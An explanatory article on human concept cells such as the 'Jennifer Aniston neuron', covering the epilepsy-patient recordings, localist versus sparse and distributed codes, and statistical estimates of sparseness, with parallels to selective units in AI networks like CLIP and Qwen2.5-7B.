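# Concept cells in the human brain and what they teach about interpreting single units in AI

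## What does it mean for one neuron to represent one thing?

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, place or object among those tested, across very different pictures of it and sometimes to its name as well. Researchers record them in people with severe epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Since 2005, neuroscientists and psychologists have disagreed about what such a cell represents. Some think it codes for the one thing that makes it fire, while others think it is one member of a large group of cells that codes for that thing, and that it also belongs to the groups for many other things. The dispute now matters outside neuroscience because researchers who study artificial neural networks also find single units that respond to one person or topic, and want to know what those units represent.

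*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes the best-known concept cell, a neuron in a patient's left hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. The patient looked at 87 pictures on a laptop. The neuron fired to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures. Gosline (2005), in *Why your brain has a ‘Jennifer Aniston cell’*, generalized from this result, suggesting to readers of New Scientist that anyone obsessed with reruns of the sitcom *Friends* probably had at least one such cell.

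Artificial networks have close parallels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with text. One of its units responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, and Fortune (2021) reported that it also responded to the word "spider". In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Qwen2.5-7B for units that respond strongly and consistently to prompts about one person or place. A single unit ranked first for Barack Obama, and it still ranked first under most misspellings and rephrasings of his name.

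In all these cases, researchers see that a unit responds to X and not to the other things tested, and conclude that X is represented there. The evidence covers a single unit and a sample of stimuli, but the conclusion is about how a whole brain or network stores X. Drawing that conclusion requires assumptions about untested stimuli and unrecorded units.

### Where the neurons are

Concept cells lie in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), the inner side of each temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, the amygdala just in front of it, and the neighbouring entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex. Visual information has already been through a good deal of processing when it reaches the MTL. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how early visual areas respond to local detail such as the slant of an edge, while later areas respond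 to whole faces and project directly to the MTL. The MTL's main function is memory. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes the case of H.M., whose surgeons removed much of the MTL on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, and he lost some recent ones, but he did about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge.

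### Units, activations and directions

A unit in an artificial network takes in numbers from elsewhere in the network, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. "Unit" can also mean one recorded neuron in a brain, whose activity is measured by counting its electrical pulses, or spikes, in a short window of time. An experimenter can read every activation in an artificial network at once and rerun the same input as often as needed, whereas the electrodes in a patient pick up a few dozen of the roughly one billion neurons in the MTL.

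The activations of all the units in one layer of a network are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A feature direction is a direction in this space that represents one property. It may run along a single axis, in which case one unit represents the property by itself, or it may involve several axes.

Suppose a layer has two units. Anything French raises both activations by 1, while anything edible raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The Eiffel Tower then gives (1, 1), sushi gives (1, −1) and a baguette gives (2, 0). Half the sum of the two numbers reveals exactly whether the thing is French, and half the difference reveals whether it is edible, yet neither property has a unit to itself. Someone who watched only the first unit would see it respond to the tower, the sushi and the baguette. Researchers call a unit like this, which responds to several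 unrelated things, polysemantic. (Networks can also hold more feature directions than they have units, a kind of crowding known as superposition.)

### Three ways to code eight people

The terms for localist and distributed codes go back to a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart. As Plaut and McClelland (2010) summarize it in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a localist code matches units to things one-to-one, while a distributed code represents each thing as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define a sparse code as one that represents each thing by the strong activity of a relatively small set of units. These sets may overlap, so a sparse code can also be distributed.

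Here are eight people in three codes, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one.

| Person | Eight units, one each | Three units | Pairs from five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10000000 | 000 | 10100 |
| Ben | 01000000 | 001 | 10010 |
| Carla | 00100000 | 010 | 10001 |
| Dev | 00010000 | 011 | 01100 |
| Eva | 00001000 | 100 | 01010 |
| Finn | 00000100 | 101 | 01001 |
| Gita | 00000010 | 110 | 00101 |
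| Hal | 00000001 | 111 | 00011 |

The eight-unit code is localist. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares it to a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key. It is easy to read, but N units can represent at most N things. The three-unit code is dense and distributed, like the binary codes computers use to store characters. On average half the units are active, and N units can represent 2 to the power N things, which is eight for three units. The code built from pairs lies between these two. Five units yield ten possible pairs, of which the table uses eight. With two units in five active, this code is barely sparse, but it becomes sparse as units are added. A hundred units yield 4,950 pairs, and each pair uses 2 per cent of the units.

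A researcher who can watch only the first unit in each code will see a difference between the codes if she shows all eight people. The localist unit responds only to Ann, the unit from the pair code to three people (Ann, Ben and Carla), and the unit from the three-unit code to four (Eva, Finn, Gita and Hal). But if she has time to show only four of the eight, picked at random, the localist unit responds to exactly one of them in half of all possible draws (those that include Ann) and to none in the rest. The unit from the pair code responds to exactly one in 43 per cent of draws, and the unit from the three-unit code does so in 23 per cent.

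The difficulty is clearer in the larger pair code, where each of the hundred units takes part in the patterns for 99 people. If an experimenter presents ninety of the 4,950 people, chosen at random, any given unit has about a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one of them. It would then look like a unit for that person, even though it also responds to 98 others.

Neuroscientists can estimate how sparse a code is from neurons recorded one at a time, provided they record enough of them. This is possible because, for units that are simply on or off, the average fraction of units that respond to a person equals the average fraction of people a unit responds to, as Foldiak and Endres point out. In the five-unit code, both averages are two fifths. Neuroscientists write *a* for the fraction of stimuli to which a unit responds, and a smaller *a* means a sparser code. The average has to include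 units that never responded to anything, though, and experimenters are most likely to miss those.

A unit can respond to several things and still be part of a localist code. Plaut and McClelland, who argue against localist theories, concede that a localist unit often becomes partly active for things similar to its own. In a model of reading with one unit per word, for example, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue". Localist theories also usually allow several copies of each unit, so finding many active units does not rule them out.

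A deeper problem is that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. The same reading model has units for letters in particular positions, which are localist with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because a word activates several of them and each one is used in many words. The first unit of the pair code responds to Ben, Carla and Ann, but its activity alone doesn't determine how to describe what it represents. If those three are the staff of one bakery, it is a localist unit for that staff.

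### Four claims about a selective unit

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together four statements that a researcher might make after finding a selective unit:

- The unit responds to X.
- The unit responds only to X.
- An observer can read X from the unit.
- The system needs the unit for X.

The easiest of these claims to establish is that a unit responds to X. Even so, researchers must decide how far above its resting level a unit's activity has to rise to count as a response, and a strict threshold can make a broadly responsive unit look selective.

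Saying that a neuron responds only to X is a claim about every possible stimulus, and no experiment tests them all. Földiák pointed out in 2002, three years before the Aniston recording, that a cell's response to very few of the stimuli shown is not conclusive evidence of extremely narrow tuning, since nobody knows how it would react to the rest. Three members of the team that recorded the Aniston neuron report in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that when the team repeated the experiment within a day, using more pictures related to Aniston, the neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A similar overlap appears in Qwen2.5-7B. The top-ranked unit for Helen of Troy is also the top-ranked unit for Troy, and Japan shares its top-ranked unit with the Empire of Japan. Yona and colleagues measured activations at the last piece of each name, which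 is the same within each pair, so the overlap may owe as much to the wording as to the meaning.

Whether an observer can read X from the unit depends on what the alternatives are. Among the original 87 pictures, a simple threshold on the neuron's firing separated the photographs of Aniston by herself from all the others without error. Once pictures of Kudrow are added, a burst of spikes no longer shows which of the two women is on the screen. It also depends on who does the reading. Plaut and McClelland remark that the retina contains every visual detail a person needs to recognise a face, but it cannot recognise anybody. AI researchers meet this problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that a successful probe proves only that the information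 is there. The information may be left over from an earlier step, and the rest of the network may not use it.

Finding out whether a system needs a unit requires interfering with that unit. Nobody removed the Aniston neuron, but its discoverers believe that the patient did not need it to recognise Aniston or remember who she was. They think it mattered for forming new memories involving her. H.M.'s case makes the first claim plausible, since he could still recognise people with most of his MTL gone. The second claim is a hypothesis about what cells of this kind do. Saying that a system needs a unit for X is therefore incomplete without specifying the task, such as recognising X or forming new memories about it.

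The experiment is easy in artificial networks. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Obama unit by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the unit affects what the model can retrieve about Obama. It is weaker evidence that the model needs the unit, because multiplying by −3 reverses the unit's output rather than just silencing it, and a network might still work without a signal but fail when that signal is reversed.

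None of the last three claims follows from the one before it. The toy codes show why a unit's selectivity doesn't determine whether the code depends on it. The first unit in the three-unit code responds to half of the people, but removing it makes Ann indistinguishable from Eva, Ben from Finn, Carla from Gita and Dev from Hal. In the pair code, all eight people still have different patterns after any one unit is removed. A localist code with two units for Ann could also lose either one and still identify her, even though both respond only to her.

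Neuroscientists have drawn up similar lists. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality, partly because neuroscientists report considerable uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for a representation. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) defines a response as specific to X with respect to another feature if it still follows X when that feature is held constant. A neuron can meet this definition without responding only to X. Invariance means responding alike to very different presentations of the same thing. It is the most striking property of concept cells, but it doesn't show that a neuron responds to only one thing, since a neuron could respond to every photograph of Aniston and also to every photograph of Kudrow.

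Philosophers often add the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists this alongside carrying information and being useful to the system. The 2005 recordings seem to include an example. One patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for pictures of the Sydney Opera House, and a signal from the patient's hippocampus, probably the combined activity of a few neighbouring neurons, rose for both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera".

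## What did the recordings from epilepsy patients find?

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes help these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but scans and scalp recordings don't always show where it is. When they don't, surgeons insert thin probes into several suspect areas and monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks, until enough seizures have occurred to locate the source. Some forms of epilepsy involve the MTL, so some of the probes end there. Doctors choose the sites on medical grounds alone, and neuroscientists record from whatever neurons are nearby.

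### From a wire to a unit

In their 2014 review of the method, Rey and colleagues describe how researchers thread wires 40 micrometres wide through the hollow centre of each probe, leaving a few millimetres sticking out beyond the tip. In a typical bundle, eight wires record and a ninth serves as a reference.

A single wire can pick up spikes from several neurons. To separate them, researchers filter the signal, mark each deflection that stands out from the noise, and use software to group the deflections by shape, a procedure called spike sorting. Each group is called a unit, or a multi-unit if the shapes are too similar or too noisy to separate. Researchers also check the timing, because a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike. If many spikes in a group come within three milliseconds of the previous one, they can't all be from the same cell.

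A selective neuron can go unnoticed if the spikes aren't sorted by neuron. One wire in a patient's left hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 4 per cent of them came from a neuron that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and about 1 per cent from another neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal. The response to the Taj Mahal was invisible in the unsorted signal. If sorting had put both neurons' spikes in one group, they would have looked like a single unit that responds to two unrelated things.

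### The morning screening and the later test

Patients can look at only about a hundred pictures in half an hour, so researchers first have to find out which pictures are worth studying. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did this in screening sessions with an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. They chose some after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. To keep patients attentive, the researchers asked them to press a key to report whether each picture showed a human face.

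The team quickly analysed the screening data and picked out the pictures that had drawn a response from at least one unit. If there were too few, they used the ones that had come closest. They tried to start the testing session soon after the screening, because recording conditions can change within hours and they wanted to record from the same neurons again. In the testing session they showed the chosen pictures along with other views of the same people and things, three to eight views of each. The views of a person differed as much as possible in clothing, size and angle. An average testing session had 89 pictures, with multiple views of about 14 people or things mixed with single pictures of others. In 18 of the 21 testing sessions, the team also showed names as text.

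The second session also protects against flukes. With about 47 units and 94 pictures, a session yields more than 4,000 unit-picture pairs, and a few may look like responses by luck. The published results come from the testing sessions, so a lucky response would have had to occur twice to be included.

For each unit and picture, the team counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median of the six presentations. They considered it a response if the median was at least two spikes and was more than five standard deviations (a measure of how much the baseline usually varies) above the unit's average baseline count.

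The Aniston neuron fired so rarely between pictures that a median of 0.82 spikes would have met the first condition, which made the two-spike minimum the effective threshold. If a picture made the neuron fire on only two of its six presentations, the median would have been zero and the picture would have counted as producing no response.

### The results of 2005

The team recorded 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units) in eight patients. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures in a session. Responses began about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which is late for a visual response. In monkeys, neurons in the last purely visual area before the MTL respond after about 100 milliseconds. Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to turn what the eyes see into something memory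 can use.

A unit that responds to one photograph of a person might be responding to the person or to something in that photograph. To tell these apart, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. For a unit that had responded to a picture of Aniston, the analysis starts with a threshold that no picture's spike count exceeds and lowers it step by step. Each step gives the share of Aniston pictures with spike counts above the threshold (the hits) and the share of all other pictures with counts above it (the false positives). The area under the curve of hits plotted against false positives is the probability that a randomly chosen Aniston picture makes the unit fire more spikes than a randomly chosen other picture, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and a unit with no preference for her would give 0.5.

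The researchers then repeated the calculation 99 times for each unit, each time replacing the Aniston pictures with the same number of randomly chosen pictures. They called the unit invariant if the original area was larger than all 99 others, which should happen by chance about once in a hundred tries.

Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed the test. Thirty-eight were invariant for a particular person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a kind of food. The test was slightly lenient because the researchers ran it for people with at least one picture that drove the unit, while the random sets didn't have to include such a picture. That could add a few false positives to the one or two expected by chance, but it is very unlikely to account for 51. A different test, an analysis of variance, found 49.

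The invariant units differed in how reliably they distinguished the preferred person from others. Half of them had an area of 0.94 or more, and the best reached 1.00, but the lowest area was only 0.76. At 0.76, a picture of the preferred person draws a stronger response than another picture only about three times in four. The responsive units that counted as invariant were 11 of 20 in the parahippocampal cortex, 27 of 60 in the hippocampus, 8 of 30 in the amygdala and 5 of 22 in the entorhinal cortex. The researchers thought these numbers too small to establish differences between the regions.

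Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of these were multi-units, so each may have combined signals from two neurons that responded to one person or object each. The other two were single units, so that explanation is much less likely for them.

### Aniston, Berry and the Sydney Opera House

The area under the ROC curve for the Aniston neuron was 1.00. The neuron fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture of her alone appeared, and almost none at other times. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, but the analysis grouped those pictures with the "others". The area would have been lower if the analysis had counted them as pictures of Aniston.

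A neuron in another patient's right hippocampus responded to a wider variety of stimuli. It fired in response to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (a role she had recently played), and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not fire in response to other drawings or to pictures of Catwoman that were not of Berry. The area under its curve was 0.99. Shared visual features can't explain the whole pattern, because her written name has no skin tone or eye shape in common with a photograph of her.

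Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded both to pictures of a particular person or thing and to the written name, but not to other names. Six were in the hippocampus, one in the amygdala and one in the entorhinal cortex.

The Sydney Opera House signal came from a multi-unit in a left hippocampus. It rose for the building's written name but not for the words "Eiffel Tower". The patient had mistaken the Baha'i Temple for the Opera House, so the researchers treated the two buildings as a single landmark in the ROC analysis, which gave an area under the curve of 0.97. The result fits the idea that the neurons followed what the patient believed the picture showed, but it is weaker evidence than the Berry neuron. The signal may have risen for both buildings because they look alike, and since a multi-unit combines the activity of several neurons, one neuron could have responded to the buildings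 and another to the words.

A later experiment, summarised in a review by Rey and colleagues, gave better evidence that these cells follow recognition. Researchers flashed pictures so briefly that patients recognised them only some of the time. The neurons fired when the patient recognised the picture and stayed silent when the patient did not, even though the picture and its duration were the same.

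### Why the discoverers did not claim one neuron per person

Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that the medial temporal lobe (MTL) has a sparse and explicit code. The code is explicit in the sense that an observer could in principle tell who is in a picture from a very small number of neurons. They cautioned that this does not imply that each neuron codes for only one thing. Some units responded to more than one person or object, and the study tested only a tiny portion of all possible stimuli. They had also quickly found pictures that drove these cells, which suggested that each cell might respond to other things too.

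To illustrate the third reason, suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each neuron codes for exactly one of them, with the same number of neurons for each. A set of 100 pictures would then include the right picture for only 1 per cent of the neurons. The team found responses in 13 per cent of their units, which suggests that each neuron responds to many things. The argument is weaker if the brain devotes more neurons to familiar things, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures of familiar things.

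### Spoken names

In 2009 Quian Quiroga and three colleagues published a second study, in which patients also heard names spoken by a computer. National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* reports that they recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients and presented each person or thing as three pictures, a written name and a spoken name. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, an article that argues for grandmother cells, quotes the study's descriptions of two neurons. One, in the left hippocampus, fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, but to nothing else. The other, in the entorhinal cortex, fired only to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name.

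National Geographic reports that the Oprah neuron became a thousand times more active when her face or name appeared. Increases this large reflect how little the neurons fire at rest as much as how strongly they respond. The Aniston neuron's rate, for example, rose more than 500-fold, from about 0.03 spikes per second to about 16.

The responses to speech are even harder to explain by appearance, since a voice has no visual features. They don't prove that the sound of a name reaches the neuron by a separate route, though, because hearing "Oprah Winfrey" may lead a patient to picture her face. Earlier experiments had shown that MTL neurons that fire when patients see a picture also fire when they merely imagine it. It also remains unclear whether the Oprah neuron responds to Winfrey herself or to something she and Goldberg have in common.

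Five neurons in the study responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had never met before. These responses must have developed within a day or so. A concept cell's preference can therefore develop without years of exposure, although patients see the researchers often while in hospital.

### Responses that are nearly all or nothing

Six presentations of each picture are enough to detect a response but too few to compare two responses reliably. The comparison matters because neurons in visual cortex typically have graded responses. One may fire strongly to a face seen from the front and less strongly as the face turns away, so an observer can use its firing to tell the views apart. If concept cells did the same, they would carry information about the picture as well as the person.

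Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, tested this with 30 presentations of each stimulus. They screened six patients in Buenos Aires in the usual way, chose a few people or things whose pictures had triggered a response, and presented each one as three pictures, a written name and a spoken name. Of 450 units, 35 responded to at least one person or thing, for a total of 47 "identities" (each is one unit's response to one person or thing). One hippocampal neuron responded to all five stimuli for the actor Jackie Chan, and its firing rate rose from about 4 spikes per second to about 14.

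For 36 of the 47 identities, the unit responded more to the three pictures of that person or thing than to pictures of others. Its responses to those three pictures were also similar. When both pictures in a pair drew a response, the responses differed significantly in strength in only 20 per cent of pairs and in timing in 8 per cent. The researchers also trained a decoder, a small statistical program, to guess from a unit's spike count which of the three pictures was shown. It beat chance for only 7 of the 35 units. For one neuron that responded to the Argentine celebrity Charlotte Caniggia, it was right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. But a decoder that only had to distinguish stimuli for a preferred person from stimuli for someone else beat chance for 33 of the 35 units.

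Rey and colleagues call this a nearly binary code, because a unit tends to respond at close to full strength or not at all. Responses to names fit this description less well. When a unit responded to both a picture of a person and their written name, the responses differed in strength in 35 per cent of pairs and in timing in 44 per cent. For spoken names, the figures were 37 and 55 per cent. An observer could therefore sometimes tell from one cell whether the patient had seen a face or read a name. The researchers estimate that two pictures of a person activate about 80 per cent of the same MTL neurons, compared with about 40 per cent for a picture and a written name.

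A cutoff can make graded responses look binary, because anything below it counts as no response. To check for this, the researchers lowered the cutoff from the usual five standard deviations to four. That added 25 responses to the original 134, including some that had looked real by eye. The decoder, which uses no cutoff, gave much the same results as the statistical tests. The evidence for an all-or-nothing response to photographs is therefore fairly good. It would be stronger if the experiment had included faces halfway between two people, where a graded neuron would be easiest to recognise.

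A neuron's responses to different things can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018) used the same repeated presentations with pictures of different things. Thirty-seven of their 81 responsive units fired to more than one picture. One fired to a Boeing airliner, the inside of an aircraft cabin and Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. Among pairs of pictures that drove the same unit, only 14 per cent differed significantly in response strength. Nobody could tell from that neuron's spike count whether the patient was looking at the actor or the aeroplane, so that information would have to come from other neurons.

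### How rare are cells that respond to pictures and names?

In 2005, units that responded to both pictures and a written name made up 6 per cent of the responsive units and less than 1 per cent of all units recorded. In the 2020 experiment, 13 of the 47 identities (28 per cent) passed the test for pictures and also drew responses to both the written and the spoken name. Such responses were more common in the hippocampus than in the amygdala. Even if a different unit responded to each of the 13 identities, those units would make up less than 3 per cent of the 450 units.

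In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded a larger sample of 1,415 units from 17 patients. They found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these (6 per cent of all units) also responded to the written name. Part of the rise since 2005 may come from the definition, because a unit needed only one picture and one name to qualify. These cells also fired when patients retold a story from memory. In the hippocampus and amygdala, their activity rose in the five seconds before the picture for that part of the story appeared.

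Niediek and colleagues reserve the term "concept cell" for those 86 units. Other researchers use it much more loosely. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* classifies 138 MTL cells, a third of those recorded, as concept cells based on a screening task with pictures. Anyone who compares published counts has to check whether a cell qualified by responding to a picture, to several pictures of the same person, or to a name as well.

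Cells that meet the looser definition are still characteristic of the MTL, since only about 5 per cent of cells in the medial frontal cortex met it. But such cells may also exist outside the MTL. An abstract presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes neurons in the temporal pole with invariant responses to pictures and names. The temporal pole is the front tip of the temporal lobe, and many researchers regard it as the main hub for general knowledge.

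### What screening does to the sample

The 2005 study used the morning screening session only to choose pictures. Its 993 units included every unit recorded during a testing session, whether or not it had responded that morning. But the pictures had already triggered a response, or nearly done so, in some neuron in that patient. The 13 per cent of units that responded is therefore not an estimate of the share of MTL neurons that would respond to 14 people or things picked at random.

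*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* offers a rough comparison without this selection. It describes recordings from 25 patients who saw 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories of objects. Of 4,917 units, 785 (16 per cent) responded to at least one picture. That share is close to the 2005 figure, but it took 100 different objects to reach it, whereas the 2005 testing sessions concentrated on about 14 people and things. Different criteria for a response may also partly explain why it took more objects to reach a similar share.

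The researchers' choice of pictures also biases the results. MTL neurons are most likely to respond to pictures of the patient's relatives, the patient and the experimenters, then to celebrities, and least likely to respond to strangers, so Rey and colleagues recommend tailoring the set to each patient. This makes responses easier to find, but it over-represents concept cells for film stars and relatives in the published record. The share of neurons that respond to a typical picture in these experiments is also probably higher than the share that would respond to most things a patient knows.

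Screening misses neurons whose preferred person or thing is not among the pictures shown. Niediek and colleagues point out that any of their unresponsive units might have turned out to be a concept cell if they had shown the right picture. The more selective a neuron is, the more likely screening is to miss it. Highly selective neurons may also fire so rarely that spike sorting never isolates them.

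The selection biases measurements of invariance less. Rey and colleagues argue that a neuron's response to a picture in the morning does not determine how it will respond to two new pictures of the same person and to the name. Their data support this. When a unit responded to one of the new pictures, the probability that it also responded to the other was 0.75, almost the same as the 0.78 they found when they included the original picture.

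The argument does not extend to selectivity. Rey and colleagues limited each follow-up session to between three and five people or things so that they could show everything 30 times. A unit that responded to only one of them had been tested on at most four others, and even in these small sets, 7 of the 35 units responded to more than one.

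## How many things does one concept cell respond to?

A patient may know tens of thousands of people, places and objects, but researchers can test a neuron on only about a hundred of them. The share of those hundred that make the neuron fire is evidence about its sparseness, *a*, which is the share of all the things the patient knows that would make it fire. If a patient knows 20,000 things and a neuron responds to exactly one of them, *a* is 0.005 per cent.

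### Estimating sparseness from a sample

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated *a* from a larger set of recordings by the group that found the Aniston neuron. They treated every neuron as binary, so that it either responds to a picture or doesn't. Suppose a neuron sees S pictures and responds to s of them. If *a* were known, the probability of that result would follow the binomial distribution:

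C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the S pictures drive the neuron. But *a* is the unknown, so the calculation has to run in the other direction. Waydo and colleagues assumed that before the experiment every value of *a* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under that assumption every count from 0 to S is equally likely too, with probability 1/(S + 1). Bayes' rule divides the binomial probability by this number, which gives the probability density of *a* after the experiment:

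(S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

The curve peaks at s/S, and its mean is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred, the peak is at 1 per cent and the mean is about 2 per cent. There is a 95 per cent probability that *a* is below 4.6 per cent. For a neuron that responds to none of the hundred, the mean is still about 1 per cent, largely because of the starting assumption that *a* is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 per cent as between 50 and 51 per cent.

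One neuron therefore reveals little, but a session in these recordings had an average of 42 units and 88 pictures, giving about 3,700 unit-picture pairs that together reveal much more. Waydo and colleagues worked out how likely each combination of responsive units and effective pictures would be for a given *a*, assuming that the neurons respond independently and all have the same *a*. They then calculated a curve for each session and averaged the curves.

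The data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the 2005 study's response threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the averaged curve had a mean of 0.54 per cent and a peak at 0.23 per cent. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the mean was 1.2 per cent and the peak was at 0.70 per cent. The researchers concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

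Even these small percentages amount to many neurons and many objects. If the MTL has about a billion neurons, 0.54 per cent of them is more than five million neurons active for a typical picture. Waydo and colleagues used an estimate from earlier work on vision that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. If that is right, each neuron responds to between about 50 and 150 of those objects.

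### Why most responsive cells seem to respond to one thing

As in the code built from pairs of units, a cell that responds to about a hundred things can easily look as if it responds to only one. If *a* is 0.54 per cent and 88 people and things are tested, the binomial formula gives a cell a 62 per cent chance of responding to none of them, a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8 per cent chance of responding to two or more. About 78 per cent of the cells that respond at all therefore respond to exactly one. If the patient knows 20,000 things, each of those cells would respond to about 108 of them.

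Showing more pictures would reveal such a cell, but the number needed rises steeply with the cell's selectivity. Suppose an experimenter has found one thing that drives a cell and then tests the cell on others chosen at random from the 20,000. The table shows how many she must test for a 95 per cent chance of finding a second that drives it, and how long that takes at a hundred pictures per half hour.

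| Things the cell responds to | Further things to test | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | about 550 | just under 3 hours |
| 10 | about 5,700 | 28 hours |
| 2 | about 19,000 | 95 hours |

To rule out a single extra item with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher would have to test 95 per cent of everything the patient knows, which isn't feasible when recording conditions can change within hours. But three hours of well-chosen pictures might be enough to show that a typical cell responds to more than one item, if the estimate of 0.54 per cent is about right for typical cells.

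### Biases in the estimate

The estimate more than doubles when the threshold drops from five standard deviations to three. Neither threshold is the correct one, though Waydo and colleagues note that many apparent responses below three standard deviations are noise.

Some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and including them makes the code look sparser than it is. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive units, the means rose to 0.9 and 1.8 per cent. They call this bias small, although the exclusion raised the lower mean by two thirds.

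The choice of familiar pictures and the failure to detect very quiet cells bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode (a probe made of four wires) in one part of the hippocampus, yet researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode. If the missing cells belong to the same system but respond to fewer stimuli, the true *a* could be much lower. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound, but that holds only if these two biases outweigh the one from cells with other functions.

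The number of things a cell responds to also depends on how many things the system keeps track of, which is uncertain too. Waydo and colleagues suggest that the cells may signal that something is familiar or was seen recently, rather than what it is. The total might then be a few hundred items instead of tens of thousands. A cell with the same *a* would respond to only one or a few of them, and a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

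The assumption that all cells share one value of *a* fits the data poorly. If *a* were 0.54 per cent for every cell, an average session should have 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 pictures that drive at least one unit. The sessions actually averaged 16.4 such pictures, which is close to the prediction, but only 7.9 responsive units, about half the predicted number. Since each of those pictures drove at least one unit, the responsive units responded to at least two pictures each on average, compared with a predicted 1.3.

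Waydo and colleagues judged the agreement good, noting that the numbers of units and pictures varied from session to session. But changing *a* doesn't remove the mismatch. Collins and Jin (2007) show in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a value of 0.23 per cent gives about the right number of responsive units (7.7) but only 8.1 effective pictures. The responses are concentrated in fewer cells than they would be if all cells shared the same *a*.

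### A few busy cells and many nearly silent ones

The physicists Collins and Jin had a theoretical reason to expect this. If the brain has cells that each stand for one person or memory, those cells must get their input from other cells that can describe any face or scene, including ones the patient has never seen, and only a distributed code can do that. A brain with grandmother cells would therefore contain two kinds of cell with very different sparseness, and fitting one value of *a* to both would give a value in between that describes neither.

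Collins and Jin fitted a model with two populations to numbers from the 2005 study, treating its 993 units as about 2,000 neurons. The fit gave about 5 per cent of the neurons an *a* of 4 per cent, and the other 95 per cent an *a* of 0.023 per cent. They then assumed that for every neuron detected there were about 30 in range of the electrodes, most of them silent throughout. This lowered the second figure enough for each cell to stand for one of roughly 100,000 categories, so they concluded that the data were compatible with grandmother cells.

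Their exact figures are unreliable because they seem to have misread one of the inputs. They took 51 to be the number of units that responded to a single picture in the screening sessions, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues report it as the number that passed the invariance test in the later testing sessions. The factor of 30 is also rough because it relies on the tetrode estimate.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, had better data. In 2008, another team had published counts of how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, in sessions averaging 97 pictures. For each model, Magyar and Collins found the parameter values that made these counts most probable. The table compares the observed counts for 1,194 hippocampal units with the counts expected from the fitted values.

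| Pictures that drove the unit | Units observed | Expected with one shared *a* | Expected with two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,019 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 114 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
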